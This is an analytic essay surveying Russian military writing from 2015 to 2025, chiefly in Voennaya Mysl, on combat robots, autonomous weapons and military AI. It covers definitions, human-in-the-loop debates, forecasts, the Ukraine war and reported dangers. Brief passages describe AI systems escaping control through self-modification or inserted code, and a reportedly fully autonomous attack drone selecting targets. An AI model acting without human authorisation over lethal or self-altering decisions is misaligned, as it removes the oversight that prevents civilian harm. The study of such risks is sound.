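# Autonomous weapons and military AI in the Russian journal Voennaya Mysl, 2015–2025

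## What is Voennaya Mysl, and how far does it speak for the Russian military?

Voennaya Mysl ("Military Thought") is the Russian Defence Ministry's monthly journal of military theory. Officers and defence scientists use it to argue about how future wars will go and what Russia's forces will need to fight them. Between 2015 and 2025, combat robots, autonomous weapons and artificial intelligence (AI) became regular subjects. Over much of the same period, Russia took part in UN talks on whether to restrict autonomous weapons, so outsiders can compare what its officers wrote in the journal with what its diplomats told other governments.

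The journal first came out in 1918 as Voennoe Delo ("Military Affairs"). After several changes of name, it has had its present title since 1937. During the Cold War its covers were marked "For Generals, Admirals, and Officers Only", and the CIA obtained issues through Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West. The public has been able to subscribe since 1989. The ministry publishes the journal, and the General Staff, the central planning body of the armed forces, supervises it. The print run was only 1,580 copies in 2018.

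### Authors, readers and neighbouring periodicals

*Defining Russian Military Science* (Bartles, 2021), a book review for the NATO Defense College in Rome, lists the journal's intended readers: senior officers, specialists in the Defence Ministry's research institutes, the teachers and students of military academies, and the defence industry. Its contributors come from much the same circle, and some hold very high posts. Colonel General V. B. Zarudnitskiy, the head of the General Staff Academy, wrote in the January 2021 issue about the character of future conflicts. *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (Fink, 2021) calls Voennaya Mysl the flagship journal of the General Staff. It is also one of many ministry publications. *How successful is Russia's military propaganda media?* (Luzin) counts 21 newspapers and magazines, most of them inherited from the Soviet period.

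Analysts seldom cite Voennaya Mysl alone. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola 2025), which compares Russian and Chinese writing on military AI, also draws on several other periodicals of differing standing. Vestnik Akademii Voennykh Nauk ("Bulletin of the Academy of Military Sciences") belongs to a formally non-governmental academy, although Valery Gerasimov, the Chief of the General Staff, has been its president since 2021. Armeysky Sbornik ("Army Collection") is a Ministry of Defence publication, a practical magazine for officers serving with the troops that has less room for theory. Vooruzhenie i Ekonomika ("Armament and Economics") covers how the state plans and buys weapons. Arsenal Otechestva ("Arsenal of the Fatherland") is closer to a trade magazine for the arms industry.

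The same people write in several of these periodicals, so a view that appears in three of them may come from one person. Major General V. M. Burenok, a reserve officer, is probably the best-known Russian author on military AI. He is president of the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences and once headed the 46th Central Research Institute, which studies weapons procurement for the ministry. He published on AI in Vooruzhenie i Ekonomika in 2018 and in Voennaya Mysl and Arsenal Otechestva in 2021.

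### What an article is evidence of

Voennaya Mysl prints open disagreement among officers, even though the ministry owns it and the state directly controls military research. *Vision Impossible?* (Eklund, 2015) explains that the Military Scientific Committee, which answers to the Chief of the General Staff, steers this research. Eklund read the journal in Russian for the years 2008 to 2015 and found more than 20 articles on the purpose and condition of military science. Some contributors declared the discipline to be in crisis. Major General I. N. Vorobyev and Colonel V. A. Kiselyev complained that it lagged behind the United States and NATO. In December 2014 three contributors accused the "top managers" of the military reform of ignoring new ways to judge the quality of research. Eklund acknowledges relying on this one journal, but that is a minor limitation when the question is what its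 editors will print.

The full-scale invasion of Ukraine did not end this candour, at least on technical matters. In July 2022 Lieutenant General G. V. Yeryomin and Colonel S. N. Chorny wrote that the existing means of fighting drones were ineffective, and described the failings of Russian radars, missiles and jammers. Their article is one of three from the journal in *Translations of Russian Military Journal Articles on War, AI, and Autonomy* (2022), published by CNA, an American non-profit that researches security questions. None of the three criticises the war itself. Yeryomin and Chorny use the official phrase, calling it a "special military operation" to protect the two separatist republics in eastern Ukraine. Officers could evidently still criticise Russian equipment in print, but these articles are not evidence that they could criticise the policy.

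Articles are also good evidence of which terms were current and when. Nikolay Tyutyunnikov, a retired lieutenant colonel, compiled 2,778 entries of terms and definitions from the issues published between 1996 and August 2017. Bartles uses this compilation to test the popular Western belief that Russia seized Crimea in 2014 by following a worked-out theory of "hybrid war". The journal's earliest discussion of hybrid war dates from late 2015, and Bartles reasons that such a theory would probably have appeared there before anyone acted on it. The inference is fair, but an army can keep a plan secret, so the absence of earlier articles in an open journal cannot rule one out.

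Bartles also objects to quoting one author as "the Russian view". Tyutyunnikov found seven different definitions of "strategy", and none of the definitions he collected is official merely because the journal printed it. Bartles recommends that analysts read many articles together and look for the range of Russian opinion.

Orders, budgets and adopted doctrine are in other documents, such as the state armament programme or the concept for the use of AI that the ministry adopted in 2022. Contributors to the journal may know the ministry's intentions only from outside. Colonel of Justice E. A. Glukhov, a military lawyer whose August 2022 article CNA also translated, wrote that the Russian military would move to creating groups of fully autonomous drones by 2035 at the latest. He cited "central media" for this, so the passage is a second-hand press report rather than a statement of the ministry's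 plan. Glukhov also wrote that Russian law barely regulates military AI, especially in unclassified legal acts. A reader of the journal cannot find out whether classified orders fill the gap.

Puranen and Kukkola write that the debates in the journals "do not entirely align" with how the armed forces and the ministry view and prepare for future conflicts. In the years before 2022, many theorists came to treat armed struggle as only one part of war, and perhaps not the decisive one, since information and psychological pressure might achieve as much. The armed forces meanwhile went on planning and developing weapons for limited high-technology wars and for nuclear deterrence. The large conventional war that followed in Ukraine fitted the theorists' expectations badly.

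In the sixth issue of Voennaya Mysl for 2022, Lieutenant General A. V. Serzhantov and two co-authors reported that military experts agreed large-scale wars were unlikely before 2030. According to CNA, they wrote this after the invasion of Ukraine had begun. Perhaps they did not count the "special military operation" as a large-scale war. If so, we can learn from the sentence what vocabulary was permitted, but very little about what the General Staff expected.

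Puranen and Kukkola still use the articles as their main material because, they argue, professional debate forms the shared assumptions that leaders later rely on to design strategy and choose weapons. That seems right, and it suggests giving some authors' articles more weight than others. Burenok's former institute works on procurement, so his views on which machines are worth building are probably closer to actual decisions than Glukhov's proposals for new laws.

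### The basic terms

A military robotic complex (RTK, from the Russian *robototekhnicheskii kompleks*) is an unmanned military machine, on land, at sea or in the air, together with its control equipment. The definition does not require the machine to make decisions. Glukhov's example of an RTK is the Uran-9, a ground vehicle with a cannon, a machine gun, anti-tank missiles and a flamethrower. It has very little autonomy, and in exercises in 2021 operators steered it in real time from about 1.5 kilometres away.

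An automated command system (ASU) is a computer system that helps commanders plan and control their forces. Such systems date back to Soviet times. Puranen and Kukkola explain that even the most developed ones are expert systems, which apply rules that people wrote in advance and do not learn.

Russian authors call this automation and contrast it with intellectualisation, the addition of machine learning and other AI methods to weapons and command systems. An automated air-defence computer might rank approaching aircraft by speed and distance according to a fixed formula. An intellectualised one would have to change the formula when the enemy did something its programmers had not foreseen. Burenok insisted on this distinction in an April 2021 article in Voennaya Mysl, which Fink reviews and quotes at length. He complained that it had become fashionable, in the press and in military writing,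 to apply the name AI to any object with a little simple programming. A Russian claim that a weapon "has AI" therefore needs checking before it is used as evidence.

For Burenok, the difference was a computer's ability to make decisions under significant uncertainty, using mixed and incomplete information, while the situation keeps changing. He also included self-learning, including a system's ability to rewrite its own software. Sixteen months later, Glukhov cited Burenok on the danger of confusing the concepts, then gave the same definition in almost the same words. Puranen and Kukkola report much the same definition from other Russian authors. This repetition is a sign that the term's meaning has settled, though it doesn't show that the definition is sound.

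Autonomy, in this literature, comes in degrees. Burenok wrote of robotic complexes "with various levels of autonomy", and Glukhov, in CNA's translation, sorted military robots into those with a rigid program, those under a human operator and those with AI. He then offered what he took to be the Western version of the same scheme:

- human in the loop: the machine finds and selects targets, but only a person can decide to attack;
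- human on the loop: the machine can decide for itself, while a person watches and may correct or block the decision;
- human out of the loop: the machine finds, selects and destroys targets without any person taking part.

Glukhov's scheme sorts machines largely by the technology inside them, while the Western one sorts them by what is left for a person to do. A machine with a rigid program can kill with nobody in the loop, as a naval mine does. Glukhov mentions that sailors can set the US Navy's Aegis, a ship's combat computer system, to destroy targets automatically. So a weapon can operate without human control even if it contains no AI in Burenok's sense, and using AI doesn't rule out requiring a person's order.

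Diplomats use another term, lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), for weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, although states dispute the exact definition. They discuss these weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The convention has had a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on the subject since 2017.

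### How outsiders read the journal

Much of what English readers know of this writing comes through CNA. Its largest study, *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues, 2021), came out of a year's work for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's office for bringing AI into the US forces. Before the report, the team produced more than twenty issues of a newsletter, one every two weeks, to map who was doing what in Russian AI across ministries, state companies, universities and private firms.

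Edmonds and colleagues drew on professional military journals for the CNA report, along with laws, official statements, manufacturers' product information and conference papers. For the military part, they relied more on Russian news reports. They warn that many of the people who speak and write about AI in Russia do not necessarily understand it, and they consulted CNA's specialists in autonomy on technical questions. The report surveys Russian AI as a whole, so a statement in it about "Russian military thinking" may be based on a minister's speech or a press story rather than an article in Voennaya Mysl.

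The newsletter continued after the report. Its special issue of 8 September 2022 consists of the three translated articles by Serzhantov, Yeryomin and Glukhov and their co-authors, from the journal's June, July and August issues. Whole articles are more useful than quotations because they show how much space a subject took up. Only Glukhov's is entirely about AI. Serzhantov and his co-authors give it a few sentences in a long essay on the future of war, and Yeryomin and Chorny write about shooting down drones. On this evidence, Russian officers had more immediate concerns than AI in the summer of 2022, though the "AI" in the collection's title could suggest otherwise.

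The NATO Defense College reviews have a different bias. Fink chose Burenok's article because she thought serious Russian analysis of military AI was scarce amid "breathless" coverage of particular weapons. Burenok is one of the most careful participants in the debate, so readers who know it from her review may think too highly of the others. There are also few interpreters. Fink worked at CNA and co-wrote its 2021 report, so agreement between the reviews and that report is not independent confirmation.

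Translation also introduces errors. CNA's issue lists "Sergeantov" and "Resin" first among the June article's authors. Their names are Serzhantov and Smolovy, and a translation program evidently translated the second surname, since *smola* is Russian for resin. Elsewhere, the enemy's command is to suffer an "anemic" paralysis instead of a "bloodless" one, and a chart of strike drones has become one of "percussion" drones. Readers can easily spot these mistakes, but the wrong names do more harm. Anyone who searches for other work by "Resin" will find none, and may count the article twice after seeing it under Serzhantov's name in Puranen and Kukkola.

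Both men appear correctly in the contents lists of the English edition, *Military Thought*, on East View Press's website. The publisher offers only selected articles there for free, including pieces on the laws of hybrid warfare, Russia's alliances and Ukraine as an "anti-Russia project", so casual English readers will find articles on geopolitics before those on robots. Bartles wrote in 2021 that the whole journal had been free online in Russian since 2020. That was before the full-scale invasion, and access from abroad may have changed since. Puranen and Kukkola collected their Russian articles through East View's database of military periodicals.

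## What did its authors want military robots to do, and how much did they leave to the machine?

In the seventh issue of Voennaya Mysl for 2019, P. A. Dulnev, N. P. Pedenko, S. N. Starovoitov and S. A. Sychev asked which robots the Ground Forces needed and how to judge their worth in combat. Thomas (2021) summarises the article and quotes its definition of a robot in *Russian Robotics*, a survey for the US Army of Russian military writing. The article defines a robot as a complex technical system with AI that works independently of people. It can carry out any of its built-in functions using an algorithm that it creates itself, taking into account its own condition and its surroundings.

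### Three classes and two machines

Few machines meet this definition. A vehicle that a soldier steers by radio doesn't work independently of him, and one that runs a factory program hasn't created its own algorithm. Yet when the same authors classified military robotic complexes (RTKs), they let in much simpler machines:

- programmed: the complex follows a strict program that people set beforehand;
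- adaptive: it adjusts itself as conditions change, drawing on a set of known situations;
- intelligent: it organises its own purposeful actions in real combat.

Thomas describes the human's part only for the intelligent class, where a person exercises "passive control" and perhaps makes decisions about the conduct of the operation. It is unclear whether the "perhaps" is Thomas's or the authors'. If it is the authors', they left open whether a person would make those decisions. With programmed and adaptive machines, people presumably make most decisions in advance, when they write the program or choose the situations the machine can recognise.

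The remotely steered Uran-9 has no obvious place in this scheme. The 2019 list has no category for machines under a human operator, although Glukhov's 2022 list does. Dulnev and his co-authors still named the Uran-9 among Russia's robotic strike complexes. It is an RTK in the ordinary sense, but it hardly fits their own definition of a robot.

Thomas reports that the developers of the Marker, an experimental ground vehicle, wanted it to be fully autonomous, with an operator only designating the target. The vehicle would then work out its own route from the terrain and obstacles and choose the best weapon. That makes it at least adaptive, but a description of the design can't show whether it is intelligent, because that depends on how it would cope with a situation nobody had prepared it for. Calling the whole vehicle "fully autonomous" also obscures the fact that a person still chooses whom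 it attacks. In *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots*, Allik, Fahey and colleagues (2021) similarly expect Russian robots in general to have different levels of autonomy for different functions, such as movement and engagement.

Dulnev and his co-authors judged effectiveness largely by how long a robot takes to complete a fire task and how likely it is to hit or destroy the target. These are sensible measures for a gun, but they would not account for attacks on the wrong target, which matter more as the operator does less. Thomas mentions "other factors" without listing them all, so they may have allowed for this.

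The measures fit their view that robots should add functions the army lacked instead of duplicating existing weapons. They saw American robots as a way to improve the operator's awareness, lighten his load, help with supply and manoeuvre, and provide protection and fire support. For Russia, they put robotising on-board weapons first.

### Other jobs, and the gains that authors promised

Officers in other branches proposed other uses for robots. In the sixth issue of 2019, N. V. Babin and two co-authors described engineer robots that would clear obstacles for assault troops under fire. Operators would steer them from mobile control points or portable panels, usually with one robot per assault party. In the twelfth issue, S. V. Zyuzin and his co-authors proposed batteries of four to six robotic guns run from one mobile control post.

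N. A. Rudianov and V. S. Khrushchev, also in the sixth issue, made the general case for autonomy. According to Thomas, they expected autonomous machines to resist jamming better, travel as far as their power supply allowed, and need fewer operators. They also saw an advantage in eliminating the dialogue between man and machine, which causes delays. They set out scientific and legal problems in a diagram, but Thomas found no discussion of drawbacks alongside the advantages.

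Earlier articles were less hopeful. L. N. Ilyin, Dulnev and V. G. Kovalyov complained in November 2015 that developers and users of ground robots misunderstood each other. Remote control worked only within line of sight, batteries ran down quickly, and some tasks took a group of operators, so using a robot to spare one soldier could occupy several others. In 2018 A. V. Novikov and two colleagues counted at least 600 failures of military drones under warranty in five years. They blamed defects in commercial components for 80% of these failures, and reported that up to 80% of drone components came from abroad. A 2017 article dealt with training specialists to disrupt foreign drones and robots. These are the only three Voennaya Mysl articles from 2015–2018 in the body of Thomas's survey, compared with nine from 2019. The difference may reflect what was recent when he wrote more than how often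 the journal covered robots.

M. A. Moklyakov and A. M. Bylenkov made the most ambitious numerical forecasts, in the fourth issue of 2019. They expected robots to assist with up to 50% of engineer support. Robots would make dangerous ground missions 1.6 to 1.8 times as efficient and cut casualties by 30–35%, while underwater vehicles would improve the efficiency of reconnaissance units by 25–35%. Thomas reproduces these figures without any supporting trial, calculation or baseline, so they are best read as what the engineers hoped for. The narrow ranges look like the output of a model, but that is a guess, and nobody can check a 30% cut in casualties without knowing which force it applies to and what enemy that force faces.

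Another figure, 30%, recurs from 2016 to 2025. In 2016 Sergei Makarenko, whom Allik and colleagues quote from a Russian journal on control systems, wrote that the US forces expected robots to make up 30% of their combat vehicles by 2030. Units with robots would become 2 to 2.5 times as capable. A year later S. Popov wrote in *Armeyskiy Sbornik* that robots should make up 30% of the Russian army's weapons and equipment by 2025. Glukhov, in CNA's translation of his 2022 article, repeated the 30% by 2030 and the same multiple, which he credited to American experts. He added that machines with AI would equal 52% of the number of crewed vehicles, which is about 34% of the two combined. Burenok (2025), in *Battlefield Robotization*, an article for *Vooruzhenie i Ekonomika*, still gave "more than 30%" by 2030 as the American plan.

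None of these passages includes a calculation. Popov may have borrowed an American target and brought it forward by five years. He may equally have had a Russian plan in mind, since in August 2014 the General Staff had approved a concept for using military robots, which led to a programme to create them by 2025.

### Drones and piloted aircraft

A. V. Ananyev and S. V. Filatov wrote two articles in 2019, each with a different third author, on drones that would support piloted aircraft. They mainly proposed sending drones ahead to find targets, attack some of them, and draw fire from air defences that would otherwise threaten the pilots. People would still plan the operation, with drone "directors" helping to decide the types of drone, the formation and the degree of destruction. M. A. Gudkov and two colleagues proposed a ground robot that would replace or assist the forward observer who guides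 aircraft to targets. It could start on a timer or by remote control.

These were largely plans for equipment that Russia did not yet have in service. Marcinek and Han (2023), in *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*, date Russia's first armed drone in service to late 2020. Russia's experience with drones in Syria was mostly in reconnaissance. O. V. Milenin and A. A. Sinikov, in the eleventh issue of 2019, cited the defence minister's figure of up to 70 drones operating there daily, and listed sharing airspace with piloted aircraft among the difficulties. Chatham House lists one Russian design, the Grom, as a "loyal wingman", a drone meant to fly alongside a piloted aircraft, but gives its range as "to be determined".

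Interest in robots continued after 2019. Goncharov and Ryabov wrote in the sixth issue of 2021 on AI as the main direction for military robots, and Evmenov wrote about the navy in the twelfth issue of 2023. Puranen and Kukkola's survey cites both articles, together with two other works, for the view that robots can take on combat, reconnaissance and support. This joint citation doesn't show how much freedom Goncharov and Ryabov or Evmenov would have given the machine. The survey also cites other Russian authors, from 2021 and 2023, who thought autonomous combat robots would take 10 to 15 years to develop.

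### Who decides to fire

Dulnev and V. V. Korablin had addressed this question earlier in 2019, in Vestnik Akademii Voennykh Nauk. They regarded the decision to open fire as an unsolved problem. They wrote that, for the time being, the military trusted only a human, acting by remote control, to make that decision. They were describing current practice, and in Thomas's summary they do not argue that it should last.

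The Voennaya Mysl article that Dulnev co-wrote later that year describes a similar division of labour in Unikum, a system that can control ten robots at once. Unikum assigns roles, sends machines to favourable positions and searches for targets, while an operator is responsible for the attack. How much control this gives the operator would depend on how long they had to look at each target.

In February 2019 the news agency Interfax reported that experts at the ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute had suggested using "intellectual systems" to decide on group action, movement and the use of equipment, including weapons. Thomas infers that the ministry appeared to support robots that use weapons independently, and calls this a dangerous step. The inference is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the report, because a computer that decides how to use a weapon may still need permission to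 fire it.

By August 2022 Glukhov was asking for the human role to be written into law. He wrote that neither Russian nor international law required a person to take part when a robot carries out a lethal action. He wanted the state to name the types of weapon that must never have AI, because only a person may pull the trigger. He also wanted it to list situations in which a machine must break off an attack, such as when an enemy soldier surrenders or is wounded. He accepted that AI might sometimes act without waiting for approval, for example when a missile or drone is approaching a command centre. He left it to future rules to clarify whether AI might also do so in an attack.

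Glukhov also saw that an operator's approval could become a formality. Any delay might lead to defeat, so the operator would be under pressure to press whatever button the computer recommended, like "Pavlov's dog, but only with a weapon". He proposed defining when an operator could reject the machine's advice without suffering for it. This is a better account of human control than the one in the 2019 articles, in which an operator's presence seems to be enough.

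In 2025, by contrast, Burenok wrote that the cycle from reconnaissance to strike had shrunk to minutes or even seconds, and that people now had a negative effect because they slowed it down. He wanted fewer people on the battlefield and in the control loop, and he wanted AI to do as much as possible of the analysis and preparation of decisions. That wording allows for a person to make the decision, and the robot assault units and unmanned tanks he foresaw were remotely controlled. But he proposed no rule that a person must authorise each attack. Marcinek and Han had concluded in 2023 that Russian leaders might endorse fully autonomous weapons if they became feasible, and Burenok's article contains no evidence against that conclusion.

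### The forecasts and the war in Ukraine

The 2019 articles were mainly about robots that Russia would send against others, while Yeryomin and Chorny's article of July 2022 was about drones that Russia could not reliably stop. They traced a growing share of strike drones from Libya and Syria through Nagorno-Karabakh to Ukraine, and concluded that a country without powerful armed forces could use them to change the course of a war radically. Groups of small drones could overwhelm the defences, and longer-range missiles cost too much to use against them. Yeryomin and Chorny proposed combining the sensors, guns, missiles and jammers of several branches into one system. Jamming was an important part of the system because many small drones depend on radio links and satellite navigation. But jamming an operator's link is useless against a drone that has none, an advantage of autonomy that Rudianov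 and Khrushchev had put forward three years before.

Burenok, writing after three years of full-scale war, argued that planners had given crewed vehicles an "absolutely wrong" role on the battlefield. Tanks could no longer lead an assault and instead fired from cover as armoured artillery. Piloted aircraft had almost stopped appearing over the battlefield. Ordinary trucks could not safely come within 20 to 40 kilometres of the front, so drones and ground robots carried more and more of the supplies.

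Burenok's account supports Moklyakov and Bylenkov on engineer work. Robots were doing a growing share of it, above all laying and clearing mines, because crewed engineer vehicles were so likely to be hit. He gives no percentage to compare with their 50%. The war casts doubt on their forecast that robots will prevent a third of an army's casualties. Burenok wrote that enemy drones delayed the evacuation of the wounded so badly that unacceptable numbers died. The forecast makes little sense if it leaves out the enemy's robots, and nothing in Thomas's summary suggests that Moklyakov and Bylenkov included them.

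Whether Popov's forecast of 30% by 2025 came true depends on what counts as a robot. He defined one as a mechanised complex that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on it, either autonomously or with an operator at a control panel. A small drone with a camera would fit that definition, and if every such drone counts, the army may well have passed 30%. If the forecast meant 30% of the army's tanks, guns and armoured vehicles, it was almost certainly wrong, since Burenok described the robotisation of existing armour as still in development.

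He also wrote that robots had not yet operated as a group in real, unpredictable combat. The system he proposed would compare each mission with a library of standard scenarios, then simulate the closest one to find the best plan. In the terms used in 2019, this system is closer to an adaptive machine than an intelligent one. His evidence was rather old. The works he cited on group use date from 2019 and 2022, and he cited the 2019 article by Dulnev and his co-authors to support his statement that robots still perform mostly tactical tasks in the current war.

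In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Bondar (2026) found more recent signs of drones acting in groups. She also found that ambitious claims about autonomy did not lead to battlefield success. The Kronshtadt company had promoted its large Orion drone as a step towards autonomy, but Ukrainian forces repeatedly shot Orions down, and specialists who examined the wrecks found no advanced onboard computer. Civilian engineers and volunteers started the cheap Molniya drone, and the state paid for mass production once it had proved effective at the front. In 2018, Novikov and his colleagues had wanted to end dependence on foreign parts, but it continued. Of 705 AI-related components from Russian unmanned systems, more than half came from companies headquartered in the United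 States.

Most importantly, Bondar judges that Russia has "likely" used the V2U attack drone in combat as a fully autonomous weapon, and has kept deploying it despite civilian casualties. Ukrainian specialists who took apart intercepted V2Us found a computer able to run AI software, but no communication equipment through which an operator could control the drones. In combat, the drones appeared to navigate under jamming, select targets, and use visual markings to coordinate in groups.

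The technical evidence comes from one side in the war, and observers can't see directly how a drone chose its target. Nobody could call back a drone that had no radio, but the missing radio doesn't prove that the software chose well, or that nobody had given it a particular target before launch. If Bondar is right, the crew that launches a V2U gives up even the "passive control" that Dulnev and his co-authors left to people in 2019.

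## What did its authors expect artificial intelligence to change in war, and what dangers did they see?

Burenok thought AI could radically change armed struggle, as well as the economic and information contests between states. In the April 2021 Voennaya Mysl article that Fink reviews, he listed nine possible military uses for it, including robotic weapons, reconnaissance, command, forecasting, cyber operations, propaganda, logistics and the design of future weapons.

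### Burenok's argument

Burenok expected AI systems to be as specialised as automated systems, which each handle a narrow range of tasks. He thought an AI system with a person's breadth would take too much labour to build and would be less efficient in use. The civilian industry has since moved towards broader systems, and its leading models write, program and analyse images.

He then argued that software is easier to write for a weapon than for command, because a weapon has a limited job. A commander has incomplete information, and situations in battle do not repeat, so programmers cannot prepare an algorithm for every case. So far, automation could therefore only prepare the information a commander uses to decide. Self-learning matters so much in his definition because fixed rules fail in the situations where a commander most needs help.

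In Fink's account, Burenok presented his priorities as those of armies worldwide, not as a programme for Russia. Armies would use AI to combine data from different sensors, to control groups of robots and crewed machines, and to decide which targets to destroy first and with which weapons. Nadibaidze (2022), in *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, cites him among the commentators who expected drone swarms to destroy or paralyse tanks, aircraft, ships and anti-missile systems. Burenok also thought AI might design new weapons and strategies with the help of quantum computers.

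Five problems stood in the way, in Russia and elsewhere:

- putting political and military knowledge into a form that a computer can use to detect threats;
- modelling how people reason in combat;
- letting people and machines communicate in ordinary language, including informal orders given in mortal danger;
- planning operations from many kinds of constantly arriving data;
- keeping a system learning while it is in service.

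These problems cover much of what a military staff does, so the article is closer to a research agenda than a forecast. Computers have become far better at ordinary language since then, but Bendett (2023), in *Russian military debates AI development and use*, found that Russian military writers had published relatively little about ChatGPT and similar systems. He suspected that classified discussions were more up to date.

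Burenok ended by warning that anyone who lets a system plan its own behaviour and change its own algorithms is taking "a very risky path", with consequences that nobody yet fully understands. This is hard to reconcile with his own definition, under which every true AI system can rewrite its software. He may have meant that designers should limit how far a system can change itself, but Fink's review does not indicate what limits he had in mind.

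Fink's mild criticisms concern what Burenok left out. He named the United States and China as the countries making the greatest efforts in a new technological race, but described only American programmes and avoided comparing them with Russian ones. Fink accepts that a military comparison is difficult because the countries want different capabilities, but adds that Russia's civilian AI sector is behind those of the United States and China. Without a comparison, readers of the article can't tell how close Russia was to building any of the systems it describes.

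### Faster decisions and war at a distance

D. V. Galkin, P. A. Kolyandra and A. V. Stepanov surveyed the state of military AI in that year's January issue. Puranen and Kukkola cite their article, together with three other works, for the view that AI changes command, the use of firepower, air defence and electronic warfare. Galkin and Stepanov then published an article on the safety of military AI in the April issue, which also carried Burenok's article. Its title uses the word *bezopasnost*, which can mean either safety from accidents or security against an enemy.

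In June 2022, Serzhantov, Smolovy and Terentyev gave a clearer reason for wanting to use AI in command. In CNA's translation, they argued that weapons have become so effective, and situations change so quickly, that a commander's mistakes will have worse consequences and there may be no time to correct them. They expected AI-based systems to keep decisions fast and accurate. They called this "the reality of tomorrow" and wrote that Russian scientists had taken the first steps, but named no system. CNA considers the article typical of much current Russian military writing.

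These three authors saw AI as part of a larger change to "non-contact" war, in which long-range weapons disable the enemy before the two armies meet. Wars used to begin with an offensive against ground forces at the border, but the authors expected future wars to open with strikes on government and military command, the arms industry, transport and energy. Ideally, the enemy's troops would never leave their bases. The authors admitted that this would take "absolute information awareness", including knowledge of the enemy's plans and intentions, which is a demanding condition, since no sensor can observe an intention. They also expected the continuous front line to disappear, which did not happen in Ukraine.

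They also wrote that the more complex a command system is, the more vulnerable elements it has for an enemy to attack. They were thinking of a technologically advanced opponent, but the AI-based command they wanted would have the same weakness.

Other authors hoped that AI would help tired or overloaded people. Nadibaidze cites an article by O. V. Maslennikov and his co-authors in the sixth issue of 2021, and a Russian news report, for the argument that AI would reduce soldiers' errors and mental workload. She connects this with the armed forces' reduced personnel and tight budget.

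Bendett describes a more sceptical argument among researchers at the ministry, though he does not name their articles. They argue that a neural network trained on examples from official manuals and expert knowledge would stay within the limits of that training and miss the risky or inventive solution that a good commander might find. In their view, a person's whole life experience "does not fit into any computer program in principle".

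This is a good objection to training a network on manuals, but it doesn't show that machines cannot invent. By 2017, programs that learned go and chess by playing against themselves had found strong new strategies without studying human games. Because war lacks the exact rules of those games, a military system could learn this way only from a realistic simulation of combat, and accurate modelling was one of Burenok's five unsolved problems.

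### The claim of a five- to fifteen-fold gain

Puranen and Kukkola cite two articles in Voennaya Mysl for the claim that AI might make weapon systems five to fifteen times more effective. These are Zarudnitskiy's article of January 2021 and a February 2023 article on strike aircraft by O. V. Ermolin, N. P. Zubov and M. V. Fomin. The citation doesn't show whether both articles give the full range or whether the later authors took it from Zarudnitskiy. Fink also quotes Zarudnitskiy on AI, but the quoted passages contain no such multiple. In them, Zarudnitskiy expected self-learning systems to help with everything from intelligence to strategic decisions, and he expected new forms of operation up to "a global military campaign".

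Puranen and Kukkola report no trial, simulation or combat data behind the figure, and no definition of effectiveness. If effectiveness means the chance of hitting a target, a missile that already hits half the time can become at most twice as effective. A fifteen-fold improvement would be possible only for a weapon that hits less than 7% of the time. The figure may instead refer to a measure with no such ceiling, such as the number of targets destroyed per day or per rouble.

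The figure may come from the way Russian officers compare armies. They calculate a "correlation of forces", which in its simplest form means counting each side's weapons and multiplying each type by a factor for its quality. Puranen and Kukkola note that some Russian authors treat AI as one of these factors, and they cite Zarudnitskiy for the idea that it has a disproportionate effect on the result. Suppose one side has ten aircraft with AI and the other has 100 without it. With a factor of five, the ten count as 50 and their side looks weaker, but with a factor of fifteen they count as 150 and it looks stronger. The range is too wide to show which side is stronger. The number carries authority because of Zarudnitskiy's post as head of the General Staff Academy, but it is only an expectation until someone produces the calculation behind it.

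### The dangers and the proposed remedies

Many of the dangers these authors described come from the same abilities they valued. *Problems of Using Artificial Intelligence Systems in Military Affairs* (Burenok, 2021) lists eight dangers. Burenok based the article on his talk at the Army-2021 forum and published it in the journal of the academy he heads, not in Voennaya Mysl.

Several of the eight concern law. A military AI system would have to obey international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians, prisoners and the wounded in war. Burenok asked how it would recognise an enemy who was surrendering, or tell fighters from civilians in the same place. If the system made a criminal decision, a court would not know whom to punish, and Burenok saw no obvious solution. Some specialists wanted to hold the commander responsible, but he doubted that this was right, because the commander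 could not control the system.

His evidence that existing systems break these rules is weak. He cited civilian deaths from American drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen as a failing of robotic and autonomous systems with elements of AI. But people flew those drones remotely and chose their targets, so the deaths are evidence about human decisions.

Burenok also worried that people could lose control of AI if hackers inserted malicious code or a system improved itself beyond the limits its designers intended. He wondered whether a "strong" AI, close to the human mind, could go mad under jamming, electromagnetic radiation or damage from explosions. The comparison with madness is speculative, but any damaged computer can behave unpredictably. He also worried that developers working for terrorists or "rogue" states would ignore the law from the start, and that soldiers would see no reason to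 improve their skills once machines did most of the work.

Serzhantov and his colleagues wanted AI because commanders would have too little time to correct mistakes. Gnatik (2024) sees the same shortage of time as a reason for alarm. Her article, *Militarization of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, appeared in a civilian philosophy journal and cites both Serzhantov's group and Burenok. Operators often can't see how an AI system reached its conclusion, and a faster weapon gives them less time to question it. She considers the removal of people from decisions the main threat. Her argument seems stronger wherever a false alarm could start an attack, because speed is then of little use unless the machine is also reliable.

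Writers in the journal saw manipulation as a danger to society as well as to machines. Serzhantov and his co-authors, in CNA's translation, warn of "behavioural" weapons that would use large amounts of data about people's habits to steer what they do. They point to the US National Security Agency's data centre in Utah, but a large store of data does not prove that such a weapon exists. Puranen and Kukkola found a related fear about nuclear deterrence, that AI might help an enemy find and destroy Russia's leadership or its nuclear forces in a first strike.

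As remedies, Burenok cited specialists' proposals for an international agreement and for domestic rules on how the military develops, tests and adopts AI. The rules would require designers to build in technical safeguards. He also wanted states to agree to prosecute anyone who developed systems in violation of humanitarian law. He dismissed the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI as a declaration of good intentions with no means of carrying them out. His own proposal has a similar gap, since he described no working safeguard and admitted that convincing ones did not yet exist.

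The ministry's usual answer, according to Bendett, was that the final decision always belongs to the human commander. He also reports that its researchers were studying how to foresee and limit the harm from AI in combat, and that some Russian experts expected machines to take over combat decisions eventually. Before the full-scale invasion, ministry officials had already described unprepared decision-makers and a lack of technical skills as a serious threat, and many IT workers left Russia after February 2022.

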